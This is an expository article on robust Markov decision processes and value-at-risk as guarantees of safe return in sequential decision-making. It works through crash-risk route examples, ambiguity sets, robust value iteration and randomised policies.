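# Robust and distributionally robust Markov decision processes compared with value-at-risk as guarantees of safe return

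## Returns, transition kernels and the two ways a guarantee can fail

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. Operations researchers began using these models in the late 1940s and 1950s, typically to manage inventories (Grand-Clément, 2026, lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). The same mathematics now underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it collects. The standard theory finds the rule for choosing actions that gives the best average result. But a rule with a good average can still have a single bad run that wrecks a vehicle or ruins a harvest, so people who deploy such controllers often want a lower bound on the result as well.

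Robust MDPs and value-at-risk criteria provide different kinds of lower bound on the return. A robust MDP maximises the average return under the worst model in a set of plausible models. A value-at-risk criterion, which comes from finance, maximises a low quantile of the return under a single model that the planner assumes is correct. The two approaches respond to different complaints about the standard theory. *Robust, risk-sensitive, and data-driven control of Markov Decision Processes* (Le Tallec, 2007) describes two barriers to using MDPs in practice: decision makers often lack a reliable model, and the usual solution method deals with expected performance and adapts poorly to people who care about risk.

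### States, actions and the return

At each step of an MDP, the controller observes the current state s and chooses an action a. The process then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives a reward r(s, a, s′). Together, these probabilities form the transition kernel. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that they depend only on the current state and action. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023) gives pest control on a farm as an example. The state is the pest population and the weather, the action is which pesticide to spray and how much, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. One run lasts a year, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

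A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history of the run and may randomise. A stationary policy uses only the current state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It can also represent the probability that the process continues after each step. A problem with a fixed number of steps doesn't need discounting, so γ can be 1.

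The return is a random variable. Two runs of one policy under one kernel can give very different totals, and a planner has to decide which feature of that distribution to maximise. The ordinary choice is the expectation, and the reason is partly convenience, since the best expected return v(s) from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ], with the sum over all next states s′.

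The equation works because the expectation of a total equals the expectation of its conditional expectations (the "tower property"), so a single number v(s′) can summarize everything that may happen after s′. Petrik lists two other properties that the derivation needs. Adding a known constant to a random variable must add the same constant to its expectation, and multiplying the variable by a positive factor must multiply its expectation by that factor. Value-at-risk has these two properties but lacks the tower property, so it needs different algorithms.

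Grand-Clément proves that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. Picking a maximising action in each state gives a stationary policy that no other policy can beat, including policies that depend on the whole history. This result takes the transition kernel P as given.

### One leg of a journey

Suppose a vehicle can take either a detour or a shortcut on one leg of a journey. The detour has a certain return of 60. The shortcut returns 100 if the vehicle doesn't crash and −1000 if it does. The nominal kernel, which is the best single estimate of the true kernel, gives a crash probability of 3%.

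If the crash probability is p, the expected return of the shortcut is 100(1 − p) − 1000p, or 100 − 1100p. At 3% this is 67, which beats the detour. The two routes break even at p = 40/1100, about 3.64%, so an error of two thirds of a percentage point in the estimate is enough to reverse the choice. A journey of two legs works the same way, with the rewards of the legs added and no stop after a crash, but one leg is enough to show how the guarantees differ.

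### Chance variation and model error

Suppose the vehicle takes the shortcut and crashes. The 3% estimate of crash risk may have been right, and this was one of the three trips in a hundred that end in a crash. Or the true risk may have been 6%, and the planner should never have chosen the shortcut. The first explanation is chance variation, the spread of returns between runs under one fixed kernel. The second is model error, ignorance of which kernel is true. Many authors call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty; *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the names internal and parameter uncertainty.

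Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, describe one thought experiment for chance variation and another for model error. The first fixes the model's parameters, generates many runs from the same starting state under the same policy, and compares their total rewards. The second takes several estimates of the parameters, averages a large number of runs under each, and compares the averages. Averaging over runs removes the chance variation but not the model error.

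Ten thousand independent trips on the shortcut at a 3% crash probability average about 67 each, give or take about 2, so an operator with a large fleet who cares only about the total can nearly ignore chance variation. But if the true probability is 6%, the average is about 34, and making more trips doesn't raise it. A passenger on a single trip, by contrast, gets either 100 or −1000. Mannor and colleagues draw the same contrast between a firm that adds up profits over many customers and an investor who holds one portfolio.

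Model error can be large even with a lot of data. Mannor and colleagues had the records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order catalogue firm. They split these randomly into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations each, estimated a separate 64-state model from each subsample, and computed the value of the firm's existing mailing policy. The full data gave an average value of $28.54, while the histogram of the 250 estimates has an axis running from $24 to $31. The error arises partly because the value depends on the transition probabilities through a matrix inverse, so small errors in the kernel can become large errors in the value, especially when γ is close to 1. The dependence is also nonlinear, so estimates of the value can be biased even when the estimates of the probabilities are not.

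Crash probabilities are even harder to estimate, because crashes are rare. If a shortcut's true crash probability is 6%, a hundred test trips will produce three or fewer crashes about one time in seven. A planner who sees three crashes in a hundred trips can therefore reasonably estimate the probability at 3%, but has no good grounds for ruling out 6%.

More data generally removes model error, as textbooks often say, but this depends on where the data come from. A vehicle that always takes the detour collects no data about the shortcut, however many trips it makes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes the general point that some model error remains however much data a system collects under deployment conditions, and only data from elsewhere can reduce it. This is a problem for a cautious controller, because its caution can keep it from learning about the routes it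 avoids.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. Suppose most crashes on the shortcut happen on ice. In a model with no state for the weather, ice is part of the chance variation. If we add a sensor and a state for ice, some of that variation disappears, but the planner must now estimate two crash probabilities, each from fewer trips. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for prediction problems, where a richer description of the data tends to lower the uncertainty due to chance and raise the uncertainty due to ignorance, so neither is absolute. The planner can still use the distinction, but only after fixing the states and actions.

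### Three guarantees and their quantifiers

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the observation that the actual performance of a strategy often differs significantly from what its designer expected. A guarantee is an attempt to put a floor b under that performance. Three forms of it are in common use, and they differ in what they range over:

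- **Robust:** for every kernel in the ambiguity set, the expected return is at least b.
- **Quantile:** under this one kernel, the return is at least b with probability 1 − α.
- **Percentile:** with confidence 1 − δ about the kernel, the expected return is at least b.

The ambiguity set is the set of kernels the planner wants protection against. For a given policy, the largest b that makes the robust sentence true is the policy's robust value, and the largest b that makes the quantile sentence true is its value-at-risk (VaR) at level α. Higher values are better for both, though much of the finance literature works with losses, where the signs flip. If the ambiguity set has the right structure, a robust planner can find the highest robust value with a version of the Bellman equation that takes a minimum over kernels at each step.

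The percentile form is the easiest to misread. Delage and Mannor proposed it in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* as a compromise between optimism and pessimism about unknown parameters. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, write it as a search for the policy π and the highest floor y that satisfy

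Prob[ expected return of π under P ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the unknown kernel P, given the data. This is also a value-at-risk, but of a different random variable. What varies is the expected return, and it varies because the planner doesn't know the kernel. A percentile guarantee with δ = 5% is compatible with a terrible outcome on far more than 5% of runs, as long as the good runs pay for the bad ones on average.

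Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) put several of these objectives into one formula in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*. An inner expectation averages the return over runs under a given kernel, and an outer risk measure summarises how that average varies over kernels. Using the worst case as the outer measure gives the robust objective, and using a quantile gives the percentile criterion. The VaR of the return itself does not fit the formula, because the inner expectation averages away the bad runs that VaR is meant to measure.

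A robust guarantee can also provide a percentile guarantee. If a planner builds the ambiguity set from data so that it contains the true kernel with confidence 1 − δ, the robust value is a valid percentile floor at the same confidence. This is because, whenever the set contains the true kernel, the expected return under that kernel cannot be lower than the minimum over the set. The working paper *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), which shares its title with Grand-Clément's notes, obtains its guarantee in this way, and Behzadian and colleagues prove a Bayesian version. The resulting floor may be lower than the best percentile floor available. No comparable argument derives the quantile guarantee from either the robust or the percentile form.

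### How the guarantees disagree on one leg

The table applies each form to the shortcut. The detour has a floor of 60 in every row, so a planner takes the shortcut whenever the shortcut's floor is above 60. In the percentile rows, the planner gives 90% credence to a crash probability of 3% and 10% credence to a crash probability of 6%.

| Guarantee | What the planner assumes about p | Floor for the shortcut | Choice |
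|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, α = 5% | 3% | 100 | shortcut |
| Quantile, α = 2% | 3% | −1000 | detour |
| Robust | anything from 1% to 3.5% | 61.5 | shortcut |
| Robust | anything from 1% to 6% | 34 | detour |
| Percentile, δ = 10% | 3% or 6% | 67 | shortcut |
| Percentile, δ = 5% | 3% or 6% | 34 | detour |

Under the nominal kernel, the shortcut's return falls below 100 only 3% of the time, so its VaR at the 5% level is 100 and the quantile planner chooses it by a wide margin. If the true crash probability is 6%, the shortcut's VaR is −1000, which is 1100 below the floor the planner relied on. The VaR stays at 100 for every crash probability up to 5% and drops to −1000 just above it. A robust planner whose uncertainty set includes a crash probability of 6% would have taken the detour.

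This choice has a second problem, unrelated to model error. Suppose p is 4% and the planner knows it. The shortcut's expected return is then 56, which is worse than the detour's, but its VaR at 5% is still 100. That VaR doesn't depend on how bad the crash is, and would be the same if the crash meant a loss of a million instead of a thousand. Petrik illustrates the same weakness with two distributions that have identical VaR and very different lower tails. A VaR planner can therefore be more reckless than one who maximises the average, which is an odd property for a safety criterion. This can happen whenever the probability of the catastrophe is below α.

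The planners also disagree in the other direction when the robust planner's set covers crash probabilities from 1% to 3.5%. The worst kernel in the set gives 100 − 38.5 = 61.5, slightly more than the detour, so the robust planner takes the shortcut, while a quantile planner at 2% with the nominal kernel refuses it. If the true kernel is in the set, the robust guarantee holds as stated, but the vehicle still crashes on up to 3.5% of trips. No single trip returns 61.5, and a passenger would be wrong to read that number as the minimum return for the trip.

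Model error can also make the robust planner's guarantee fail if the uncertainty set is too small. If the true crash probability is 6%, the expected return is 34, well below the guaranteed 61.5. The choice of route depends entirely on whether the upper end of the set is above or below 3.64%, and three crashes in a hundred test trips are not enough data to determine which. A wide set protects against this error, but it makes the planner give up the shortcut even when the shortcut is the better route.

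*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows a failure like the quantile planner's in a slightly richer setting. An agent plans a drive across a grid from a fixed dataset. The short route crosses three hazard cells; it has a better average return than the safe detour but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. One agent maximised expected return and always took the short route. Another minimised the average loss over the worst outcomes, which is stricter than VaR because the size of the losses counts, but it used the single best estimate of each crash probability. As long as the data contained no crash, that estimate was zero, so the agent saw no bad tail to avoid and drove into the hazard. A third agent used the same criterion with a set of plausible crash probabilities and never crashed, however few observations it had. The third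 agent's proponents designed this toy task, so the crash rates don't carry over to real roads, but the mechanism does, because no risk measure can penalise an outcome to which the model gives probability zero.

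## How robust dynamic programming guarantees worst-case expected return

A robust planner looks for the policy that solves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of E(R | π, P) ],

where 𝒫 is the ambiguity set and E(R | π, P) is the expected return of policy π under kernel P. The order of the two operations matters. The planner commits to a policy first, and the minimum then picks out the kernel in the set that is worst for that particular policy.

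Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities as early as 1973, but the present theory dates from two 2005 papers: Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both showed that, for suitable ambiguity sets, a planner can solve the max-min problem through a Bellman equation with a minimum inside it. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) reports that both also found this takes little more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists later applications in medicine, hospital management, production planning and energy systems.

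### Rectangular ambiguity sets

A "suitable" ambiguity set here is a rectangular one. For an arbitrary ambiguity set, even finding the worst kernel for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Rectangularity removes that difficulty but makes the model less realistic. It has a stronger and a weaker form.

An sa-rectangular set is a product of sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each pair of state and action, each containing probability distributions over next states. Any distribution from one of these sets can be combined with any distributions from the others. Iyengar worked with sets of this kind, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui.

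An s-rectangular set is a product of sets 𝒫(s), one for each state. Each member of 𝒫(s) is a list of distributions, one per action, so the set can constrain the distributions for a state's actions jointly while keeping different states independent. Le Tallec's 2007 thesis treated such sets, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem developed the theory in 2013. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

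Replacing the shortcut in the earlier example with two roads, one over the mountain and one along the coast, shows the difference. Each road returns 100 without a crash and −1000 with one. A cold front will ice over part of the area, and the planner knows that the two crash probabilities add up to 6% but not how the 6% divides between the roads. An s-rectangular set can represent exactly this information, but an sa-rectangular set can't constrain the sum, so it has to allow 6% on both roads at once.

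### The robust Bellman operator

An operator, in this setting, is a rule that takes one table of state values v and returns another. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator T is

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

For an s-rectangular set the planner chooses a probability π(a | s) for each action, and the minimum covers all the actions together:

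(Tv)(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σ π(a | s) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

The guarantee relies mainly on two properties of T. The first is that T is monotone, meaning that if w is at least as large as v in every state, then Tw is at least as large as Tv in every state. This holds because probabilities are never negative, so raising the values of next states can't lower any expectation, and taking minima and maxima preserves the order.

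T is also a contraction, which means that it brings any two tables closer together. Suppose v and w differ by at most d in every state, so that v is at most w + d. Adding d to the value of every next state adds exactly γd to every discounted expectation, whichever kernel applies, because the probabilities sum to 1. So Tv is at most Tw + γd. Exchanging v and w gives the reverse bound, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γd in every state. Because γ is below 1, applying T repeatedly shrinks the gap between any two tables toward zero, and exactly one table v* satisfies Tv* = v*.

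Neither argument used rectangularity. Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that T has a unique fixed point for any closed ambiguity set. Rectangularity matters for interpreting that fixed point. The operator takes a separate minimum in each state, and these separate minimisers are guaranteed to form one kernel in the set only if the set is rectangular. When they do, v*(s) is the highest robust value that any policy can achieve from state s. (For s-rectangular sets this also needs convexity, for a reason given below.) In effect, rectangularity gives the worst-case expectation a version of the tower property, so one number per state can again summarise everything that may happen later.

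### Robust value iteration, step by step

Robust value iteration applies T over and over until the table settles:

1. Start with any table of values, for instance zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in the ambiguity set that gives the lowest expected value of the reward plus γ times the current value of the next state.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these worst-case numbers. (With an s-rectangular set, steps 2 and 3 merge into one max-min problem per state.)
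4. Stop when no state's value has changed by more than ε(1 − γ). Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new table.
5. In each state, choose the action, or mix of actions, that attains the maximum.

Suppose the vehicle in the one-leg example repeats its leg every day, with discount factor γ = 0.9. After a crash, it also spends a day in the garage, earning nothing. The shortcut's crash probability is between 1% and 3.5%. On a single leg, the robust planner chose the shortcut because its worst-case expected return of 61.5 was slightly higher than the detour's 60.

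Starting from zero, the first round repeats that calculation and gives the road state a value of 61.5. In the second round, the detour is worth 60 + 0.9 × 61.5 = 115.35. The worst distribution for the shortcut again has a 3.5% crash probability, so the shortcut is worth 0.965 × (100 + 55.35) − 0.035 × 1000, about 114.9. The detour is now ahead because the calculation includes the garage day. It stays ahead in every later round, and the value of the road state approaches 600. If the planner took the shortcut every day instead, the robust value would be about 596.

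Taking the shortcut every day has an expected return of about 652 under the nominal crash probability of 3%. If the nominal kernel is right, the robust policy's expected return is therefore about 52 lower than that.

After t rounds, the error in the table is at most γᵗ times the error at the start. Grand-Clément proves that the stopping rule in step 4 leaves every value within ε of v*, and also bounds the number of rounds. For the daily journey with ε = 1, the bound is 65 rounds. With the same first-round change and γ = 0.99, it would be 873, so problems with γ close to 1 take much longer. The policy from step 5 can be worse than the values in the table, but its robust value is guaranteed to be within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum, which is 18ε for γ = 0.9 and 198ε for γ = 0.99. A planner with γ close to 1 therefore needs a much smaller ε to be sure of a good policy.

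Linear programming, the second standard method for solving ordinary MDPs, does not carry over to robust MDPs. It relies on the Bellman operator being convex in the values, but the robust operator is in general neither convex nor concave because it takes a maximum of minima. Ho and colleagues mention a recent convex formulation, but it involves exponentially large coefficients and is not yet practical.

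### Finding the worst distribution

An sa-rectangular problem requires extra work only in step 2. The planner has nominal probabilities p̄ for the next states and a value b(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) for each one, and must find the distribution p in the ambiguity set that minimizes the expectation Σ p(s′) b(s′). How hard this is depends on the shape of the set.

A common shape is the L1 ball, which contains every distribution whose absolute differences from p̄ add up to at most a radius ρ. For example, if three next states have values 10, 5 and −1 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the nominal expectation is 5 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 6.3. Moving probability m from one state to another changes two entries by m each and uses 2m of the radius, so with ρ = 0.2 at most 0.1 can move. Each unit moved lowers the expectation by the difference between the two states' values, so the worst case moves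 0.1 from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expectation falls by 0.1 × 11 to 5.2.

With a larger radius, the minimiser can remove all the probability from the best state and then start taking it from the second best. At a radius of 1.2 it moves 0.6, with 0.5 from the state worth 10 and 0.1 from the state worth 5, and the expectation drops to 0.2. The procedure only requires sorting the next states by value and making one pass through the list.

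The one-leg shortcut has only two outcomes, and a ball of radius 0.01 around the nominal crash probability of 3% allows probabilities up to 3.5%, which again gives the floor of 61.5. A radius of 0.06 allows probabilities up to 6% and gives the floor of 34.

Another popular shape uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The ball of radius κ contains every p with Σ p(s′) log[ p(s′) / p̄(s′) ] ≤ κ. The minimisation then has as many unknowns as there are next states, but it has a dual with only one, a positive number α:

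lowest expectation = max over α > 0 of −(1/α) · [ κ + log Σ p̄(s′) e^(−α b(s′)) ].

This formula follows from a result of Ho and colleagues, who solve the reverse problem of finding the smallest divergence that lowers the expectation to a given level β. That divergence is the maximum over α of −αβ − log Σ p̄(s′) e^(−α b(s′)), and β is attainable exactly when this maximum is at most κ. Writing that condition for every α and solving for β gives the dual above. The dual's objective has a single peak in α, which bisection can find. If κ is large enough to allow all the probability to be placed on the worst state, the best α goes to infinity and the formula returns that state's value.

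The minimising distribution is proportional to p̄(s′) e^(−α b(s′)). It shifts probability smoothly towards worse states, whereas the L1 minimiser only moves probability from the best states to the worst. The table compares them on the three-state example. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the L1 distance in terms of the divergence, matches the divergence radius of 0.02 to an L1 radius of 0.2. This Kullback–Leibler ball therefore lies inside the L1 ball, so its worst-case expected value can't be lower.

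| Ambiguity set | Worst probabilities of the states worth 10, 5 and −1 | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.3 |
| L1 ball, radius 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball, radius 0.02 | 0.415, 0.312, 0.273 | about 5.4 |

For safety, a bigger difference between the shapes is how they treat outcomes with a nominal probability of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives such an outcome a positive probability, so the outcome stays impossible however large κ is. If a planner has never seen a crash and sets its nominal probability to zero, a Kullback–Leibler ball offers no protection against crashes. The agent with zero estimated crash probability in the grid experiment of Löhr and colleagues had the same problem. An L1 ball does allow for unseen crashes, but it also allows physically impossible transitions,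 such as a jump to the far side of the map, unless the planner rules them out by hand.

### The guarantee and its proof

The earlier step from a robust floor to a percentile floor rests on one inequality. If the true kernel P₀ belongs to 𝒫, then for any policy π

E(R | π, P₀) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of E(R | π, P),

because P₀ is one of the kernels that the minimum runs over. This doesn't require π to be optimal or the set to be rectangular. Rectangularity only makes the right-hand side something that a planner can compute and maximise.

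The computed table can serve as a floor even before the iteration has converged, provided the starting table is low enough that the first round lowers no state's value. One safe start is to give every state the value of receiving the worst possible reward for ever, which in the example is −1000/(1 − 0.9) = −10,000. By monotonicity, the values then never fall from one round to the next, and the policy chosen from the current table has a robust value at least as high as that table. A planner who stops early therefore has a floor that is valid but lower than necessary.

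The computation does not check that the uncertainty set contains the true transition kernel, so the planner has to justify this assumption from data or knowledge of the system.

The guarantee also bounds only the mean return, so a single run can return less than the bound, as the one-leg example showed. The operator T uses only expectations, so a wider ambiguity set steers the planner away from the shortcut only by lowering the shortcut's worst-case mean return.

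### A game against nature

Robust MDPs can be read as a game between two players. The planner chooses a policy to raise the expected return, and an opponent, called nature, chooses the kernel to lower it.

For a fixed policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP with the same states. Its "action" in state s is a choice from 𝒫(s), and its reward is the negative of the planner's expected reward. This only works if nature can choose freely in each state, as decision makers in MDPs do, and the sets that allow this are exactly the s-rectangular ones. Grand-Clément uses this reading to explain why rectangular problems are tractable, since standard MDP algorithms can find the worst kernel. It also explains why robust policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration that evaluates one policy fully before improving it, requires a lot of computation, because each evaluation means fully solving nature's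 MDP.

When the set of kernels is closed, convex and s-rectangular, it makes no difference whether the planner or nature moves first. The highest expected return that the planner can guarantee by committing to a policy equals the lowest upper limit that nature can impose by committing to a kernel. The usual minimax theorems don't apply directly to the whole problem, because the long-run expected return depends on the policy and the kernel in a complicated way. They do apply within a single state, where the expression in the Bellman equation is linear in the policy for a fixed kernel and linear in the kernel for a fixed policy. The Bellman equation then extends the equality to the whole problem.

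As a result, some policy π* and transition kernel P* are best responses to each other. The optimal robust policy π* is therefore also optimal for the ordinary MDP with the pessimistic kernel P*.

Sa-rectangular problems have deterministic solutions because nature can pick the worst distribution for each action without regard to how often the planner uses that action. Each action in a state therefore has its own worst-case value. A randomised choice earns a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed the largest, so the planner loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest value. This argument doesn't need the uncertainty set to be convex.

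In an s-rectangular problem, the best policy may be randomized. With the two icy roads, if the planner always drives over the mountain, nature puts the full 6% crash risk there, and the expected return is 34. Always taking the coast road also gives 34, and the certain detour gives 60. If the planner tosses a fair coin between the two roads, the average crash probability is 3% however the ice divides, and the expected return is 67, which is higher than any deterministic policy guarantees. At nature's best reply, a 3% risk on each road, both roads have an expected return of 67, so the planner would gain nothing by always taking one of them.

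This depends on what nature knows. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, state the usual convention that nature knows the probabilities in the planner's policy but not the action the planner then draws. If nature could see the result of the coin toss before choosing, it would ice whichever road came up, and the floor would be 34 again. An sa-rectangular set in effect lets nature choose after seeing the action.

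The optimal probabilities for mixing actions can be irrational even when the rewards are whole numbers. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the planner should choose one action with probability √3 − 1, about 73%. That policy guarantees about 0.85, while every deterministic policy guarantees only 0. In each state s, the planner needs to mix at most dim 𝒫(s) + 1 actions. On the icy roads, fixing one crash probability fixes the other, so the ambiguity set is one-dimensional and two actions are enough.

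Some practitioners will dislike a randomised controller because it is harder to explain to a patient or a regulator, and because a driver who crashes on the coast road will not be comforted to learn that the route was chosen at random.

For s-rectangular sets, convexity determines whether the planner can benefit from learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a rewarding state and the other to a barren one, after which the process returns to the start. The ambiguity set contains two kernels, one for each way of matching actions to states. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses by coin toss every time and guarantees an expected return of about 2.37. A policy that tosses the coin only once, then repeats the action if it led to the rewarding state and switches if it didn't, guarantees about 4.29. If nature may also choose any mixture of the two kernels,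 it can make both actions equally likely to lead to either state. The planner then learns nothing useful from the first transition, and a stationary policy is optimal again.

### Faster algorithms for s-rectangular sets

Until recently, robust Markov decision processes with the less pessimistic s-rectangular sets took much longer to solve, because the worst distributions for all the actions in a state depend on one another. A commercial optimisation solver could solve the max-min problem in each state. With interior-point methods, however, the time per round grows in practice as A³S³ for S states and A actions, whereas an ordinary round of value iteration takes time proportional to AS².

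Ho and colleagues treat sets that limit, in each state, the total deviation of the actions' distributions from their nominal values to κ. Their algorithm starts with a trial value θ for the state and computes, for each action, the smallest deviation that brings the action's expected value down to θ. If these deviations add up to κ or less, the state's worst-case value is at most θ, and the next trial value is lower. If they add up to more, the next trial value is higher. Each step halves the interval that contains the worst-case value.

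The icy roads have the same structure, with the 6% as the budget. To lower a road's expected return to θ, nature must set its crash probability to (100 − θ)/1100. It must do this on both roads, since the planner would otherwise take the better one. The two probabilities add up to at most 6% only if θ is at least 67, which is the value of the coin toss. The detour uses none of the budget because its return is already below 67.

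The approach replaces one complicated problem per state with many small ones of the kind solved above. Apart from terms that depend on the required accuracy, a round takes time of order AS² log S for weighted L1 sets, compared with AS³ log S for the best earlier method. For Kullback–Leibler sets, it takes AS² log A. Both times are only a logarithmic factor above that for an ordinary MDP. Weighted sets based on Euclidean distance take longer, at AS³.

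Ho and colleagues measured large speedups over commercial solvers. On random test problems with 100 states, 100 actions and γ = 0.99, full robust value iteration with L1 sets took 104 seconds with their method and 4.7 hours with the fastest of three commercial solvers. With Kullback–Leibler sets, 100 states and 10 actions, the times were 160 seconds and 3.3 hours.

The comparison with earlier specialised software is more mixed. The "homotopy" method, designed for L1 sets, follows the solution as the budget grows. The new algorithm was faster on random problems with 20 or more states, by a factor of about 40 at the largest size. But the homotopy method was faster on all 15 standard benchmark problems, and on a taxi-routing benchmark it took 31 seconds while the new algorithm took 560. This is probably because each action in the benchmarks leads to only a few next states, while in the random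 problems it could lead to 30% of all states. The homotopy method is probably still the one to try first for a sparse model with an L1 set, but it doesn't handle the other sets.

### Choosing among policies with the same worst case

The max-min objective can leave ties, and it does not specify how to break them. Suppose two shortcuts both have a worst-case crash probability of 3.5%. The first shortcut's probability is known to be exactly 3.5%, while the second's is known only to lie between 1% and 3.5%. Both have a worst-case expected return of 61.5, so a robust planner is indifferent between them, even though the second has a higher expected return under every kernel except the worst one, where the two are equal.

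Abate and colleagues propose choosing a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and "best-effort", meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high under every kernel in the set and strictly higher under at least one. They prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a policy with both properties. Their motivation is that real environments are seldom adversarial. The wind around a drone, for instance, doesn't depend on the drone's flight plan.

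In their smallest example, the ordinary robust criterion does not distinguish between policies. The first action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Since ξ may be 0, every policy has a robust value of 0, including those that favour the inferior first action. Only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort.

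The algorithm begins with robust value iteration. If several policies tie, it runs a second value iteration among them under the most favourable kernel in the set and keeps those with the highest value. If policies still tie, it compares how quickly each policy's value rises as the kernel moves away from the worst case, and then how quickly the value falls as the kernel moves away from the best case.

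Abate and colleagues tested this on slippery grids where the agent can make each move in two ways. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has a range of probabilities whose maximum is that fixed value. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, found optimal robust policies, but its choice among tied actions depended largely on the order in which the model listed them. On grids with 10,000 states, it picked the best-effort action in 21% to 85% of states. Adding the second value iteration raised this to 100% and lengthened the run from about 50 seconds to about 56. On small grids, the running time rose from about 2 seconds to about 4.

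The refinement leaves the robust value unchanged, so a planner who has already run robust value iteration has little reason to skip it. It is less clear how often it will help, because the grids had a tie built into every move, whereas two actions with ambiguity sets estimated from data will rarely have exactly the same worst-case value. Near-ties are probably more common, but breaking them this way would slightly lower the guaranteed return, and Abate and colleagues leave that case to future work.

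## The independence assumption behind robust dynamic programming and what it costs

A rectangular ambiguity set lets nature choose the worst kernel separately in each state, which assumes that the planner can learn nothing about the danger in one state from the danger in another. This assumption is often false. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give two common reasons. If a planner estimates the whole kernel by maximum likelihood, the usual confidence region limits all the errors through a single constraint, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Transition probabilities can also share causes, as when a patient's genetic background affects many of the transitions in a medical model.

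### One wind over two legs

Suppose a journey has two legs, each with a detour worth 60 and a shortcut with the usual payoffs. The same wind blows over both shortcuts, but its direction is unknown. Each shortcut has a crash probability between 1% and 5%, and the two probabilities always add to 6% because wind directions that expose one shortcut more shelter the other.

Each shortcut is worth 100 − 1100p. The two values of p add up to 0.06 whatever the wind, so two shortcuts are worth 200 − 1100 × 0.06 = 134, while two detours are worth 120. A planner who knows how the wind works therefore takes both shortcuts.

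The icy roads in the previous section had a similar constraint, but both roads left from the same state, so an s-rectangular set could represent it. Here the two legs are different states. The smallest rectangular set that contains every possible wind also lets both crash probabilities reach 5% at once, which makes the two shortcuts worth 2 × 45 = 90 in the worst case. The robust planner therefore takes the two detours, which return 120. That floor is valid, but the planner gives up 14 in expected return under every possible wind.

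How much the independence assumption understates the floor depends on how the wind links the legs. If the wind always affected both equally, 5% on both would be possible, and 90 would be the correct floor for two shortcuts. Here the true floor is higher because bad conditions on one leg mean good conditions on the other.

The example also shows why a Bellman equation doesn't work for the true set. A planner who starts on the second leg faces a crash probability of up to 5%, so the shortcut guarantees only 45 and the detour is better. A planner who starts on the first leg should take the shortcut on both. The best action on the second leg therefore depends on where the journey began, but a Bellman equation assigns that leg one value and one best action. Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove more generally that, among closed convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones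 ensure, for all rewards and discount factors, that a single policy is optimal from every starting distribution.

### Why the assumption is hard to drop

Evaluating a fixed policy without rectangularity is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Grand-Clément's notes give a proof based on one of these problems, which is to decide whether a round trip on a map of towns and one-way roads can visit every town exactly once.

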